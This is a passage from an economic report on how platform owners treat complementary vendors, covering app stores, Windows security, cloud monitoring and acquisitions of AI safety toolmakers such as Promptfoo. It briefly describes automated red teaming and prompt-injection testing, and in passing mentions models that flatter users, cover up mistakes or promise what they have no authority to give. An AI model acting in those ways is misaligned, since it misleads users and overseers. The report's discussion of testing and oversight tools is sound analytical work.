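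Zhu and Liu suggest that Intel was more careful than Amazon because its partners had to make expensive investments that were useful only with Intel's technology, and they would have stopped if they expected to lose the returns. Someone reselling toys on Amazon risks much less, so Amazon can compete with its sellers and still find new ones. Gawer and Henderson's close study of one company shows how Intel tried to reassure its partners, but not how much less they would have invested without the reassurance.

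### Apple's Screen Time and the parental-control apps

The closest precedent for guardrails is parental control software for phones. Like a guardrail, it blocks some actions, records others, and needs the platform owner's cooperation to work.

Apple added Screen Time, its own version of a parental-control app, to the iPhone in 2018. In April 2019 the *New York Times*, working with the analytics firm Sensor Tower, reported that over the previous year Apple had removed at least 11 of the 17 leading parental-control apps from its store or made them drop features. Some outlets, including Fortune in Reisinger's *Apple's Crackdown on Parental Control Apps* (2019), reported that Apple had removed all 11. One of the removed apps, OurPact, had more than three million downloads, according to Tech.co. Developers also told of some businesses that were in danger and others that had already closed, Tech.co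 reported.

Apple replied the same weekend in *The facts about parental control apps* (2019). It said that several of the apps used mobile device management (MDM), a technology companies use to control employees' phones. MDM could give an app's maker access to a child's location, email accounts and browsing history, and hackers could abuse it. Apple said it had started looking into this use of MDM in early 2017, changed its guidelines that summer, and given the developers 30 days to comply. It denied that competition was a factor.

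The developers didn't believe this. Two of them, Kidslox and Qustodio, had already complained to the European Union's competition authority on 25 April, Engadget reported in *Apple accused of clamping down on apps competing with Screen Time*. In *Apple defends decision to remove parental control apps*, The Irish Times quoted Qustodio's chief executive, Eduardo Cruz, who argued that if Apple really wanted to solve screen addiction, "they would welcome competition in this space". The security company Kaspersky filed a complaint in Russia, where the competition authority ruled in 2020 that Apple had abused its dominant position.

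The timing looks bad for Apple, but iMore's *Why Apple pulled screen time apps from the App Store* points out that one event following another doesn't prove a motive, and the 2017 guidelines predate Screen Time. Apple's security argument explains why outside apps shouldn't use MDM, but not why they had no safer way to do the same job. Screen Time worked without MDM because Apple had built the necessary controls into the operating system. A group of developers asked Apple to open those controls to them, as MacRumors reported in *Parental Control App Developers Urge Apple to Make Screen Time APIs Available* (2019).

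Apple relaxed its restrictions in two stages. In June 2019 it changed its rules to let parental-control apps use mobile device management (MDM) in limited cases, on condition that they didn't sell or share the data. OurPact and other apps returned to the store. In 2021 Apple opened some of Screen Time's controls to outside developers. The new interface let an app block other apps without showing its developer which ones a child was using. This protected children's privacy and also let Apple decide how much its competitors could see.

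The category survived, though some firms in it did not. Apple never had to show that its rule was the least restrictive way to protect children. A small company that loses its main product for several months may go out of business before the rule is corrected.

### Apps that platform owners buy

A platform owner can also enter a market by buying a developer. Twitter did this in live video, where an app called Meerkat let people broadcast to their Twitter followers. Twitter bought a competitor, Periscope, and cut off Meerkat's access to Twitter's data on who followed whom. *Friends or foes?*, a survey of research on platform entry, reports that Meerkat then disappeared. Twitter closed Periscope in 2021.

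Large technology companies often discontinue the products they buy. Gautier and Lamesch (2021), in *Mergers in the Digital Economy*, examined 175 acquisitions that Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft made between 2015 and 2017. In most cases the buyer discontinued the product under its original brand within a year. Affeldt and Kesler, who studied mobile apps bought by the same five companies, found that the buyers had discontinued about half. But Gautier and Lamesch identified only one deal that might have been a "killer acquisition", in which a firm buys a potential rival to get rid of it. Large companies often want the engineers or the technology rather than the product.

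Economists disagree about how the prospect of a purchase affects other app developers. In *Kill Zone*, Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales (2020) argue that it can discourage investment. Learning to use a new app takes effort, so early adopters may not bother if they expect a platform to buy the app and offer its best features to everyone. The app then attracts fewer users, its maker has less bargaining power when the platform makes an offer, and investors have less reason to fund it. In their data, venture investment in start-ups similar to those that Google and Facebook had bought fell by more than 40% over three years, relative to the rest of the software industry.

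This evidence rests on a small number of very large deals. Platforms may buy when excitement about a category is at its peak, in which case investment would have fallen anyway. Many founders also hope to sell to a large company, so a ban on such sales could reduce investment too. Prado and Bauer (2022) studied a much larger set of acquisitions and found that venture funding in the same part of the industry rose for a while afterwards. The popular developers in Wen and Zhu's study, who innovated more under threat of platform entry, may also have been hoping for an acquisition offer.

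Both effects can be real. The prospect of a sale should encourage investment more when several platforms might bid than when the only likely buyer could build the product itself. A guardrail that works with many models has more potential buyers, including labs, security companies and cloud companies, than an app that depends on Twitter.

### From apps to safety tools

A lab can't stop an insurer from checking text before it reaches the model, so makers of simple filters have less to fear from removal than parental-control developers, whose apps Apple could block from its store. Their main problem is likely to be the kind of competition that Leyden measured, especially if a lab turns on its own filter for every customer by default, much as Apple builds features into the iPhone. In that case, new guardrail start-ups will probably become scarcer before many existing ones close. The survivors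 would probably charge more and concentrate on customers with unusual needs, such as an insurer with its own rules about which payments require a human.

Independent guardrails may suffer more than apps did, because they can be closer substitutes for the labs' own products. No outside app in Leyden's data was a near copy of Apple's product, whereas two filters that catch bank details may do almost the same job. The attention effect will probably be weaker too. Someone who hears about Google Photos can quickly try other photography apps, but a company usually has to pay for a guardrail, test it and connect it to its systems. A lab's launch might convince the company that it needs a guardrail but give it no reason to buy a second one.

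Vendors whose tools work with several labs' models can respond as the file-management developers did, by putting more effort into other platforms. This helps the vendors stay in business, but it helps customers of the lab that entered the market less, because outside tools for their model will improve more slowly.

The Screen Time case applies best to monitoring tools that need access to something only the lab can provide, such as a model's reasoning. Even if the lab's reason for restricting that access is as sound as Apple's worry about MDM, it matters whether the lab offers outsiders a safer alternative at the same time. Parental-control developers got such an alternative about two years after asking for it. A lab may replace its models several times in that period, so a monitoring company still waiting for access would miss whole generations of them.

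The app studies offer much less guidance on outside evaluators. They measure updates, prices, ratings and the number of firms, which are reasonable signs of whether customers still have good products to choose from. But all of these could improve even as outsiders lost the ability to check a lab's claims.

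## What happened to security and monitoring vendors on operating systems and clouds?

The record on Windows security covers twenty years, while the studies of app stores follow developers for months at a time. In that time Microsoft restricted outside vendors' access to Windows, gave away a competing product, promised equal treatment and began to redesign the vendors' access. Security software is also more like AI safety tools than photo apps are. It needs privileged access to someone else's platform to monitor other programs, and many people who rely on it can't judge how well it works.

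### PatchGuard and the kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls memory, files and every running program. Software inside it can monitor and block almost anything. Ordinary apps run outside it, in user mode, and can access only what the kernel exposes to them. Antivirus makers used to get more access by altering the Windows kernel while it ran, and malware writers did the same to hide their code. PatchGuard, a feature of 64-bit Windows Vista, blocked such changes no matter who made them.

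Symantec and McAfee, two of the largest antivirus makers, objected. Symantec lobbied the European Union and McAfee took out a full-page advertisement in the Financial Times, according to Virus Bulletin's *McAfee joins Vista battle* (2006). eWeek quoted a Microsoft executive, Ben Fathi, who accused the vendors of wanting to "keep the patients sick so they can keep serving up the medicine". Analysts at Gartner, a research firm, were more sympathetic. PatchGuard applied to everyone, but the analysts pointed out that it might impair only outside products, because Microsoft didn't yet sell the kinds of tool it affected, IT World Canada reported.

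The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, fined Microsoft more than $600 million in 2004. In September 2006 it advised the company to change three parts of Vista, including security. In response, Microsoft kept PatchGuard but agreed to build new kernel interfaces for security vendors, as its general counsel explains in Microsoft's *Brad Smith Press Conference Transcript* (2006). Microsoft also settled a dispute over warnings by letting an outside product notify Windows that it would alert the user to problems such as a disabled firewall. Windows would then suppress its own alert, and resume it if the user removed the product.

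Microsoft made these changes worldwide, but it still had to build the interface it had promised. It released a first draft of the specification in December 2006 (Cherry, 2007, *Draft Kernel Patch Protection API Published*). The finished version arrived with Vista's first service pack in early 2008, about a year after Vista went on general sale.

Microsoft (2009) then made a broader commitment in a public undertaking of 16 December 2009, promising that outside security products could use any Windows interfaces that its own security products used. It would publish the documentation or, where publication would be dangerous, license the interfaces royalty-free on fair terms. Microsoft had to have the documentation ready by the time outsiders received the first stable test version of the software. Microsoft (2009) had said that October that the clause responded to feedback from security vendors.

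The undertaking remained informal as far as the Commission was concerned, according to SCL's *Microsoft and EU Commission Latest*, though companies that signed the licences could enforce them in court or through arbitration. Microsoft could end the undertaking after ten years, with a year's notice. The undertaking also measured equal access by what Microsoft's own products used, so it would have given Symantec nothing in the 2006 PatchGuard dispute, when Microsoft had no comparable product.

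### Free antivirus and the consumer market

Microsoft began selling a consumer security package, OneCare, in 2006 and replaced it with a free download, Security Essentials, in 2009. In 2012 it built full antivirus protection into Windows 8 under the name Defender. A built-in product like this can keep gaining users for years without anyone choosing it.

By Windows 10, Defender stayed off while another antivirus program was protecting the computer and switched itself on when that protection lapsed. This made sense for safety, since few people notice when their antivirus subscription expires, but it also turned competitors' lapsed customers into Defender users. In slides for an industry conference, Batchelder (2015) warned antivirus makers that customers left unprotected weren't staying with their original vendor.

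Kaspersky complained to competition authorities in 2016. According to Kaspersky (2016), when a customer upgraded to Windows 10 with an incompatible version of its software, Windows removed the software without explicit consent and turned on Defender. Microsoft also gave vendors the final version of Windows 10 only days before its release, compared with two months for Windows 7 and Windows 8. A vendor that couldn't adapt its product in time would lose customers who had already paid.

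Microsoft defended itself in *Partnering with the AV ecosystem to protect our Windows 10 customers*. It said that about 95% of Windows 10 computers with an antivirus program had one that was already compatible with the latest update. On the rest, Windows temporarily disabled parts of the program and prompted the customer to install a new version. A 5% incompatibility rate at every update can be a good engineering result for the platform owner and still be a serious loss for a vendor, especially with two major updates a year.

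The Register's *Kaspersky drops antivirus antitrust complaints against Microsoft* (2017) reported that Kaspersky took its complaint to the European Commission and the German authority in June 2017. Two months later, in *Evolving our Windows approach to AV, thanks to partner feedback* (2017), Microsoft promised to give vendors more time with final versions of Windows and let them send their own renewal notices. It also replaced a brief notice about expired protection with one that stayed on the screen until the customer chose a product. Kaspersky said it was "absolutely satisfied" and withdrew its complaints. Vendors had waited about nine months for these concessions after the first public complaint, well under half the time that parental-control developers waited for Apple's interface.

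The best evidence on what free antivirus did to the consumer market comes from a 2022 merger review by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA examined the purchase of Avast by NortonLifeLock, the consumer business left when Symantec sold its corporate security arm in 2019. *Anticipated acquisition by NortonLifeLock inc. of Avast plc* (2022) found that those two firms and McAfee made around three-quarters or more of paid sales in Britain from 2018 to 2021, and that no other supplier had more than 5%. Those shares leave out Defender because Microsoft doesn't sell it separately, but the CMA found that its number of British users was very high and growing very fast.

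Independent vendors therefore lost users without necessarily losing revenue. The leading suppliers often kept 80% to 90% of customers each year once they were paying full price. The vendors also paid computer makers to install their products on new machines, and added password managers, VPNs and identity theft protection. Losing users was a greater risk for vendors such as Avast, which gave away a basic product and tried to sell upgrades. The consumer group Which? told the CMA that Defender was Avast's closest competitor in Britain.

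Defender had also become good. It had scored highly for several years in tests by AV-TEST and SE Labs, two independent testing firms, according to the CMA's *NortonLifeLock / Avast provisional findings report* (2022). Most consumers have little reason to look for an alternative when a free default works about as well.

The CMA approved the merger of two of the three largest outside suppliers, partly because Microsoft, the platform owner, was putting growing pressure on both. This is awkward for anyone who values independence, because Microsoft's success helped justify leaving fewer independent suppliers.

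### Why specialists grew in the corporate market

Companies buy endpoint security to protect laptops, servers and other devices. The CMA treated this as a separate market because it has different suppliers and products. Newer vendors such as CrowdStrike and SentinelOne grew quickly there despite strong competition from Microsoft. The table uses estimates from IDC, a market research firm, for what it calls modern endpoint security. The revenue figures are each share multiplied by IDC's totals of $6.8 billion and $8.6 billion.

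| Vendor | Share, year to June 2021 | Share, year to June 2022 | Approximate revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | 13.8% | 17.7% | $0.94bn to $1.52bn |
| Microsoft | 13.1% | 16.4% | $0.89bn to $1.41bn |
| SentinelOne | 1.7% | 2.8% | $0.12bn to $0.24bn |
| All others | 71.4% | 63.1% | $4.86bn to $5.43bn |

CrowdStrike and Microsoft each grew around 60% in a year, while vendors outside the top three rows grew 12%. The newer specialists took share mainly from older ones. In the wider market for corporate endpoint security, IDC found the same pattern in 2020, when CrowdStrike and Microsoft gained share and McAfee and Symantec lost it.

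Corporate buyers often have security staff who can test products side by side before paying for one. Their machines run several operating systems. Older antivirus software compared files with a list of known threats. The new vendors' software instead recorded what programs did on each machine and analysed the records centrally, so data from an attack on one customer could help protect the others. Microsoft had to build this too, and the specialists stayed ahead for some years.

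That lead did not last everywhere. Microsoft led the wider corporate market in 2022, according to IDC (2023), and Microsoft cites IDC figures that rank it first in modern endpoint security for 2024. But IDC's *Parsing the Modern Endpoint Protection Market* (2025) describes a fragmented market that no single vendor dominates.

### The CrowdStrike outage and the way out of the kernel

On 19 July 2024, about 8.5 million computers crashed after CrowdStrike distributed an improperly tested update to its security software. The software ran partly in the Windows kernel, where a fault stops the whole machine, whereas a crash in user mode usually stops only the program that failed. The failure disrupted tens of thousands of flights, as well as hospital appointments and businesses, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft Blames 2009 EU Agreement For World's Biggest IT Outage*.

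Microsoft pointed to its dealings with the Commission. Brussels Signal's *Microsoft blames EU for global IT outage* (2024) quoted a spokesperson as saying that the company "cannot legally wall off its operating system in the same way Apple does". The Internet Governance Project's *Mandated Interoperability & Cybersecurity* (2024) also described public policy as a contributor to the outage, and described a trade-off between open access and security.

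This argument is partly right, because the undertaking stopped Microsoft from shutting other vendors out of the kernel while Defender used it. But the undertaking required only equal access, so Microsoft could have moved Defender out of the kernel and offered the same safer interfaces to every vendor. Apple had begun to do much the same on the Mac in 2019, giving security vendors a way to work outside the kernel. By July 2024, Microsoft had also been free for more than four years to end the undertaking with a year's notice.

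Microsoft has since been working to move security products out of the Windows kernel. *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a platform on which antivirus products run in user mode, like ordinary apps, with a private preview starting that July for some members of the Microsoft Virus Initiative, its programme for security partners. Dozens of vendors had commented on the design, according to CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*, which quoted Microsoft as saying that the process had to be "equal and transparent". In June 2026 Microsoft still listed the move as part of its continuing work on resilience.

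For independent vendors, much depends on whether Defender also moves out of the kernel. If it does, Microsoft's engineers will notice when the new interface is slow or incomplete, because their own product will suffer. If Defender stays in the kernel and can observe more from there, the reform will make Windows more stable but third-party products worse. A lab that moves third-party monitors to a safer but narrower interface would also be tempted to leave its own monitor where it was.

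### Three outcomes on the clouds

Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out computers and sell software that runs on them. Most also sell tools for monitoring and securing what their customers run. Three kinds of outside supplier have faced this competition, with different results.

Datadog sells software that gathers measurements and logs from a company's servers and applications and displays them together. Amazon had its own monitoring service, CloudWatch, before Datadog existed, but Datadog's revenue still grew from about $360 million in 2019 to about $2.7 billion in 2024. Its product works across clouds and with a company's own machines. It takes some data from CloudWatch, for which Amazon charges, and collects the rest with a small program that customers install on their servers. Amazon could therefore make Datadog's product worse but would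 struggle to cut off its data. Amazon also has little reason to try, because a company that monitors its rented servers with Datadog still pays Amazon for the servers.

Elastic and MongoDB had a harder time because they published their code under open-source licences, which gave Amazon what it needed to compete with them. Elastic makes Elasticsearch, a search engine that many companies use to look through logs, and MongoDB makes a database. Amazon began selling a hosted version of Elasticsearch in 2015, and Elastic had no right to a share of the revenue.

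MongoDB changed its licence in 2018 to require anyone selling the software as a service to publish the code behind the whole service. Three months later Amazon launched its own database, DocumentDB, which imitated MongoDB's interface. When Elastic changed its licence in 2021, Amazon took the last open version of its software, renamed it OpenSearch and kept developing it. Elastic added an open-source licence again in 2024, but by then OpenSearch was an established rival.

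Both companies still grew, with MongoDB reaching annual revenue of about $2 billion and Elastic about $1.5 billion by 2025. The licences probably explain only part of this growth, because each company also built a hosted service and sold it on all three large clouds, including Amazon's. Makers of free safety tools face a similar risk. A lab can adapt an open testing tool and offer it to customers, and a later change of licence wouldn't apply to the versions already published.

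Wiz's software scans a company's systems on several clouds and shows the security weaknesses in one place. The company did well enough that Google, which owns a cloud platform, agreed in March 2025 to buy it for $32 billion. Google promised that Wiz would keep working with rival clouds. The deal closed a year later, after American, European and other authorities cleared it unconditionally, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Google Completes $32 Billion Acquisition of Wiz* (2026).

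The European Commission's *Commission approves Google's acquisition of Wiz* (2026) explains why European regulators approved the deal. The Commission considered what would happen if Google bundled Wiz with its other products, or if Wiz stopped working with other clouds, and found that customers could switch to several credible competitors. It also concluded that the data Google would gain about rival clouds was not commercially sensitive and that other security companies could generally obtain it. Google's position behind Amazon and Microsoft in cloud services also supported approval.

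SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, argued in *Google to absorb a key player in cloud security* that Google could absorb Wiz's neutral view across clouds into its own business. Its later *EU sides with Big Tech*, a statement from civil society groups, objected that the European Commission's decision on the acquisition ignored the growing concentration of cloud services. The Commission didn't need to establish that Wiz would stay neutral, because it was asking whether customers would still have alternatives, and they could have those either way.

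Google has a commercial reason to keep its promise because it trails Amazon and Microsoft in the cloud market. But regulators cleared the deal without requiring Google to support other clouds, and the incentive would weaken if Google became the leader. The deal closed only in March 2026, so it is too early to tell from Wiz's record under Google whether that incentive is enough.

### Five conditions for survival, and where each one failed

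Having customers on several platforms helped Datadog, Wiz and the endpoint specialists, since each could offer a single view that no platform owner's tool matched. It helped consumer antivirus makers less. They also sold software for Macs and phones, but told the CMA that Apple and Google design their systems not to need separate antivirus protection. Working on several platforms protects a vendor if customers have the same problem on each.

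A product that can't work without the platform's cooperation needs guaranteed access to interfaces. The 2009 undertaking was in force during Kaspersky's dispute but didn't prevent it, because Kaspersky's complaint was about upgrades, defaults and time to adapt rather than access to interfaces. Datadog grew without any comparable guarantee, and collecting its own data gave it some of the security that a legal right would have provided.

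Expert buyers can tell a good tool from a merely convenient one, which helps explain why specialist vendors grew among companies while Defender spread among consumers. But these buyers also made Microsoft the largest endpoint security vendor. IDC notes that companies are reducing their number of security suppliers to work more efficiently. An expert may reasonably choose a slightly weaker product if it comes with software the company already uses and saves staff time.

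CrowdStrike gained ground by improving faster than older vendors and, for a time, faster than Microsoft. Elastic improved its product quickly too, but until 2021 Amazon could use the improvements. Improving quickly is also risky when a tool runs in a sensitive place, as CrowdStrike's 2024 outage showed. A failure like that may lead customers to prefer a slower supplier, or give the platform owner a good reason to restrict everyone's access.

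The Commission's ability to act made a clear difference in 2006. Microsoft had already been fined, had a court case pending and wanted to sell its product in Europe, so it changed the product before release. The changes protected access for vendors in general, but Symantec and McAfee, which had fought hardest for them, still lost ground with business customers to newer rivals.

The European Commission's power to review purchases is also less certain than the Wiz case suggests. Google's purchase of Wiz did not meet the revenue thresholds for EU review, despite its price. The Commission could review it only because Google asked it to and at least three countries, Cyprus, Ireland and Sweden, could have examined it under their own laws. Many makers of AI safety tools have far smaller revenues than Wiz, so a lab might buy one without needing approval from any competition authority.

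Of the five conditions, customers on several platforms and expert buyers seem to matter most, because they give a vendor income that the platform owner can't easily take away. Interface rights and regulators mainly give a vendor more time, which helps if it has a better product to sell. In the consumer antivirus market, fewer and fewer vendors had one.

### Protecting customers without auditing the platform

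None of these vendors was responsible for holding the platform owner to account. Antivirus software looks for malicious programs on Windows. It doesn't assess whether Microsoft wrote Windows carefully or told regulators the truth about it. Datadog can show a customer that a cloud service is slow, but the customer has no right to an explanation of what went wrong inside Amazon.

Security vendors sometimes expose a platform's faults. In 2021, researchers at Wiz found a flaw in Microsoft's Azure that could have given an attacker access to thousands of customers' databases. This was useful to the public, but Wiz looked for the flaw and published it by choice. Google now owns Wiz, so a similar discovery about Google Cloud would embarrass Wiz's parent company, while one about Azure would embarrass a competitor.

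The firms that test antivirus products are closer to AI evaluators. AV-TEST and SE Labs judge Microsoft's product alongside its rivals, and the CMA could draw on their results instead of relying on Microsoft's word. This works because anyone with a Windows computer can run Defender, feed it thousands of malicious files and count how many it misses. An outside evaluator can test a lab's released model in a similar way through its API, but has no such access to unreleased models or to the way a lab uses its models internally.

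## Which AI safety tools have labs, clouds and security firms built in or bought?

Datadog and CrowdStrike grew into large public companies while competing with platform owners. Bigger firms have bought many young makers of AI safety tools before it was clear whether those companies could do the same. Promptfoo, for example, agreed to sell itself to OpenAI two years after its founding. Most of the buyers, however, have been security companies rather than labs.

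### Who bought the toolmakers

The table lists 14 deals from August 2024 to November 2026. It covers the better-known ones, so the proportions are only rough. The trade publication SecurityWeek tracked 13 deals involving AI companies in 2025, up from eight in 2024 (Kovacs, *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*). The table draws on Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) for the most recent deals. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.

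| Announced | Target | Product | Buyer | Type of buyer | What became of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2024 | Robust Intelligence | Model testing and guardrails | Cisco | Security | Became part of Cisco AI Defense |
| Mar 2025 | Weights & Biases | Experiment records, evaluation and monitoring | CoreWeave | Cloud | Kept its own name |
| Apr 2025 | Protect AI | Model scanning and testing | Palo Alto Networks | Security | Joined the buyer's AI security platform |
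| Jun 2025 | Invariant Labs | Guardrails and scanning for agents | Snyk | Security | Joined the buyer's agent security tools |
| Aug 2025 | Prompt Security | Monitoring and filtering of staff AI use | SentinelOne | Security | Joined the buyer's security platform |
| Aug 2025 | Humanloop | Prompt testing and evaluation | Anthropic | Lab | Closed in September 2025 |
| Sep 2025 | Statsig | Product experiments on live users | OpenAI | Lab | OpenAI promised to keep serving customers |
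| Sep 2025 | CalypsoAI | Guardrails and red teaming | F5 | Security | Became F5 products |
| Sep 2025 | Lakera | Guardrails and red teaming | Check Point | Security | Joined the buyer's AI security range |
| Nov 2025 | SPLX | Red teaming | Zscaler | Security | Still offered |
| Jan 2026 | Langfuse | Monitoring and evaluation | ClickHouse | Other software | Still offered |
| Mar 2026 | Promptfoo | Evaluation and red teaming | OpenAI | Lab | Still open source |
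| Aug 2026 | Enkrypt AI | Red teaming and guardrails | Anaconda | Other software | Still offered, with a free plan |
| Nov 2026 | Dreadnode | Red teaming | CrowdStrike | Security | Deal still open on 9 November |

Security companies made eight of the 14 deals, if we count Cisco and F5, which also sell networking products. Labs made three, other software companies made two, and CoreWeave, which rents out computers for AI work, made one.

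Even a count of three may overstate how many safety tools the labs have bought. Statsig helps companies compare versions of a product on live users, so it is only loosely a safety tool. Anthropic hired Humanloop's founders and most of its staff but reportedly didn't buy its software, and customers had to move elsewhere when the product closed. Promptfoo is the only specialised safety tool in the table that a lab bought and kept running.

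Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the three largest cloud providers, do not appear in the table. They have mostly built their own tools, although Google also gained software that checks the security of customers' AI systems when it bought Wiz.

A toolmaker that belongs to a security company is more independent of labs than one that belongs to a lab. Palo Alto Networks has no frontier model to defend, and because its customers use models from several labs, it has a commercial reason to find faults in all of them. But security companies increasingly need the labs' help. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group that included Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. A security company that hopes to be in the next group has a reason to stay on good terms with the lab.

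The new owners may also change what the tools test for. Security departments have budgets for preventing prompt injection and data leaks, but they are less likely to pay for tests of whether a model flatters its users or covers up its mistakes. A toolmaker could stop developing such tests under its new owner even if it stayed independent of the labs.

Some independent suppliers remain. Agent Security Index compares six commercial red-teaming platforms and lists no outside owner for three of them (Mindgard, Adversa AI and Gray Swan). Large companies make a larger share of the leading free tools. The index ranks ten open-source tools by their stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, a rough measure of popularity. Four of the top five come from OpenAI, Nvidia, Tencent and Microsoft, and the other comes from Giskard, a start-up.

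### Promptfoo before and after the sale

Ian Webster started Promptfoo as a spare-time project while leading a team that built products on language models at the chat service Discord. Existing security scanners couldn't detect whether a chatbot was vulnerable to prompt injection or would promise a customer something it had no authority to give, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*.

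Promptfoo can run ordinary evaluations. A developer writes a file that lists prompts, the models or applications to test, and the criteria for a good answer. The software sends the prompts and scores the answers against fixed rules or with an automated grader, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026) explains. An insurer could use it to test whether a claims assistant promises payment dates.

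Promptfoo can also attack an application automatically. Software agents pose as users or attackers and talk to the application through its normal chat window or API. When an attack succeeds, Promptfoo records it, analyses why it worked and uses the result to try a more penetrating attack. The faults it looks for include a customer service bot that reveals the contents of a database and a homework tutor that offers political opinions.

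Promptfoo had 23 employees when it announced the sale. Webster and D'Angelo wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used it, that 130,000 were active each month, and that teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500 (more than 125 of the largest American companies by revenue) relied on it. Far fewer of those companies seem to have been paying customers. The Next Web reports that just over 30 were running the paid platform in July 2025. It also noted that Promptfoo's website listed teams at Anthropic and Google among its users.

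OpenAI (2026) announced its purchase of Promptfoo on 9 March. It planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its month-old platform for running AI agents inside companies. Frontier would have built-in security testing and reports to help customers document their tests and meet regulatory requirements. Its early customers included Uber and the insurer State Farm, according to The Next Web. These companies were about to let agents work in their internal systems, so they had good reason to want testing included.

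OpenAI also promised to keep building the open-source project, and Promptfoo's founders promised to keep supporting "a diverse range of providers and models". So far the public evidence is consistent with both promises. The code is still under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change or sell it. Agent Security Index recorded a new release on 25 October 2026 and changes to the code as late as 9 November. Promptfoo still advertises side-by-side comparisons of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others on its project page.

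But a list of supported models doesn't show how well or how quickly the tool supports each one. Promptfoo's *Release Notes* give a baseline from before the sale: in November 2025 it added support for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, all in the month they came out. If support for new Claude and Gemini models starts to arrive weeks after support for new GPT models, that will be an early sign that the tool is becoming less neutral. Eight months is too short to expect much decline, especially while OpenAI is trying to win customers who use Claude.

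The MIT licence gives users some protection if OpenAI changes its mind. They could take the latest open version and develop it themselves, as Amazon did with Elasticsearch. They could also check the code for scoring rules that favour OpenAI's models. But the licence doesn't oblige OpenAI to publish future improvements, and anyone continuing the project alone would have to replace both the staff who now work for OpenAI and the parts that run on Promptfoo's servers, which generate many of its attacks by default. The free edition limits users to 10,000 attack attempts a month.

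OpenAI has since made Promptfoo more important by winding down Evals, its own hosted evaluation service. On 3 June 2026, OpenAI (2026) told customers about the closure and recommended Promptfoo as the replacement. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, customers could no longer edit their evaluations after 31 October, with shutdown scheduled for 30 November. The migration guide tells customers to recreate their tests by hand and warns that scores may not match, particularly when a model does the grading.

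This seems good for customers who want to compare labs, because Promptfoo runs on a customer's own machine and keeps its tests in a portable file, whereas Evals kept them on OpenAI's platform. But Evals could also test other labs' models, as OpenAI's *Evaluate external models* describes, so the change doesn't show that OpenAI has become more willing to support comparisons. Customers who chose Promptfoo because no lab owned it have lost that advantage, even if the software has improved.

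Langfuse, a competitor, publishes a guide for moving evaluations from Promptfoo and suggests that customers can run both tools during the move. Langfuse acknowledges in the guide that it has no equivalent of Promptfoo's red teaming. A customer who left Promptfoo completely would need a second tool for red teaming, perhaps Nvidia's garak or Microsoft's PyRIT.

### What labs and clouds supply themselves

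Labs and cloud providers were making their own safety tools long before OpenAI bought Promptfoo. The table lists some of the main ones. An open classifier is a model that anyone can download and run to sort text into categories such as "safe" and "harmful".

| Tool | Supplier | What it does | Terms | Works with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation API | OpenAI | Classifies harmful text and images | Free, closed | Text or images sent to OpenAI |
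| OpenAI Guardrails | OpenAI | Checks inputs and outputs | Open source | Mainly OpenAI's API, adaptable to others |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | Classifies text under a policy the user writes | Free, open classifier | Any model |
| Petri | Anthropic | Uses agents to probe a model for bad behaviour | Open source | Any model |
| Llama Guard | Meta | Classifies prompts and answers | Free, open classifier under Meta's licence | Any model |
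| ShieldGemma | Google | Classifies harmful content | Free, open classifier under Google's terms | Any model |
| Model Armor | Google Cloud | Screens prompts and answers | Paid above a free allowance | Any model |
| Bedrock Guardrails | Amazon | Filters inputs and outputs | Paid by use | Any model |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Microsoft | Filters harmful content and detects attacks | Paid above a free allowance | Any model |
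| PyRIT | Microsoft | Runs scripted attacks | Open source | Any model |

Most of these tools work with more than one lab's models, so an outside guardrail vendor is more likely to lose customers to a free product than to one tied to a single lab. This fits the theory that labs benefit when complements to their models are cheap. A lab that gives away a classifier may lose nothing by letting its rivals' customers use it too.

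Free classifiers can also help the vendors they compete with. A small guardrail company can download gpt-oss-safeguard or Llama Guard and adapt it for hospitals or banks instead of paying to train a classifier from scratch. Its competitors can download the same classifier, so the company has to make its money from the adaptations and customer service. It also depends on OpenAI or Meta to release the next version.

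Cloud companies have a stronger reason than labs to make cross-model tools, because they rent out models from several labs. An insurer that uses Claude and an open model through Amazon will want one filter for both. But cloud companies aren't neutral between labs, since Amazon and Google hold large stakes in Anthropic and Microsoft holds one in OpenAI. Even when their filters let customers change models, they tend to keep customers on the same cloud, because the rules, logs and bills are all in one account.

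Labs run the safety tools most closely tied to their models inside their own services, where customers can't remove or inspect them. Labs have begun to show customers a little more of what these tools do. In June 2026 OpenAI added a Safety Usage Dashboard to its API platform, according to its *Changelog*.

OpenAI uses one of its strongest testing tools, GPT-Red, only internally. GPT-Red is an AI system that attacks OpenAI's own models, and it helped make GPT-5.6 more resistant to prompt injection. According to *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI considered it too effective to release. This is a reasonable precaution, since criminals could use the same attacks on other companies' products. But customers running Promptfoo may be using a weaker test than OpenAI does, and they can't repeat the stronger test to check OpenAI's results.

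Labs also sell security agents, which look for flaws in a customer's software. Anthropic launched Claude Code Security in February 2026. OpenAI made its equivalent, Codex Security, more widely available on the day it announced the Promptfoo purchase. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for investigating vulnerabilities and checking that repairs work. These products run on the labs' own models and compete with security companies for the same budgets. They can make customers much safer, but they reveal little about the lab's model because they examine the customer's code.

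### Shared suppliers that lost their neutrality

When a lab buys a stake in a company that also serves its rivals, the rivals may leave before the lab has done anything wrong. Scale AI is the clearest example. It organises large numbers of people to write and label training data for labs, and it also evaluates models. Its customers included Google, OpenAI and Meta.

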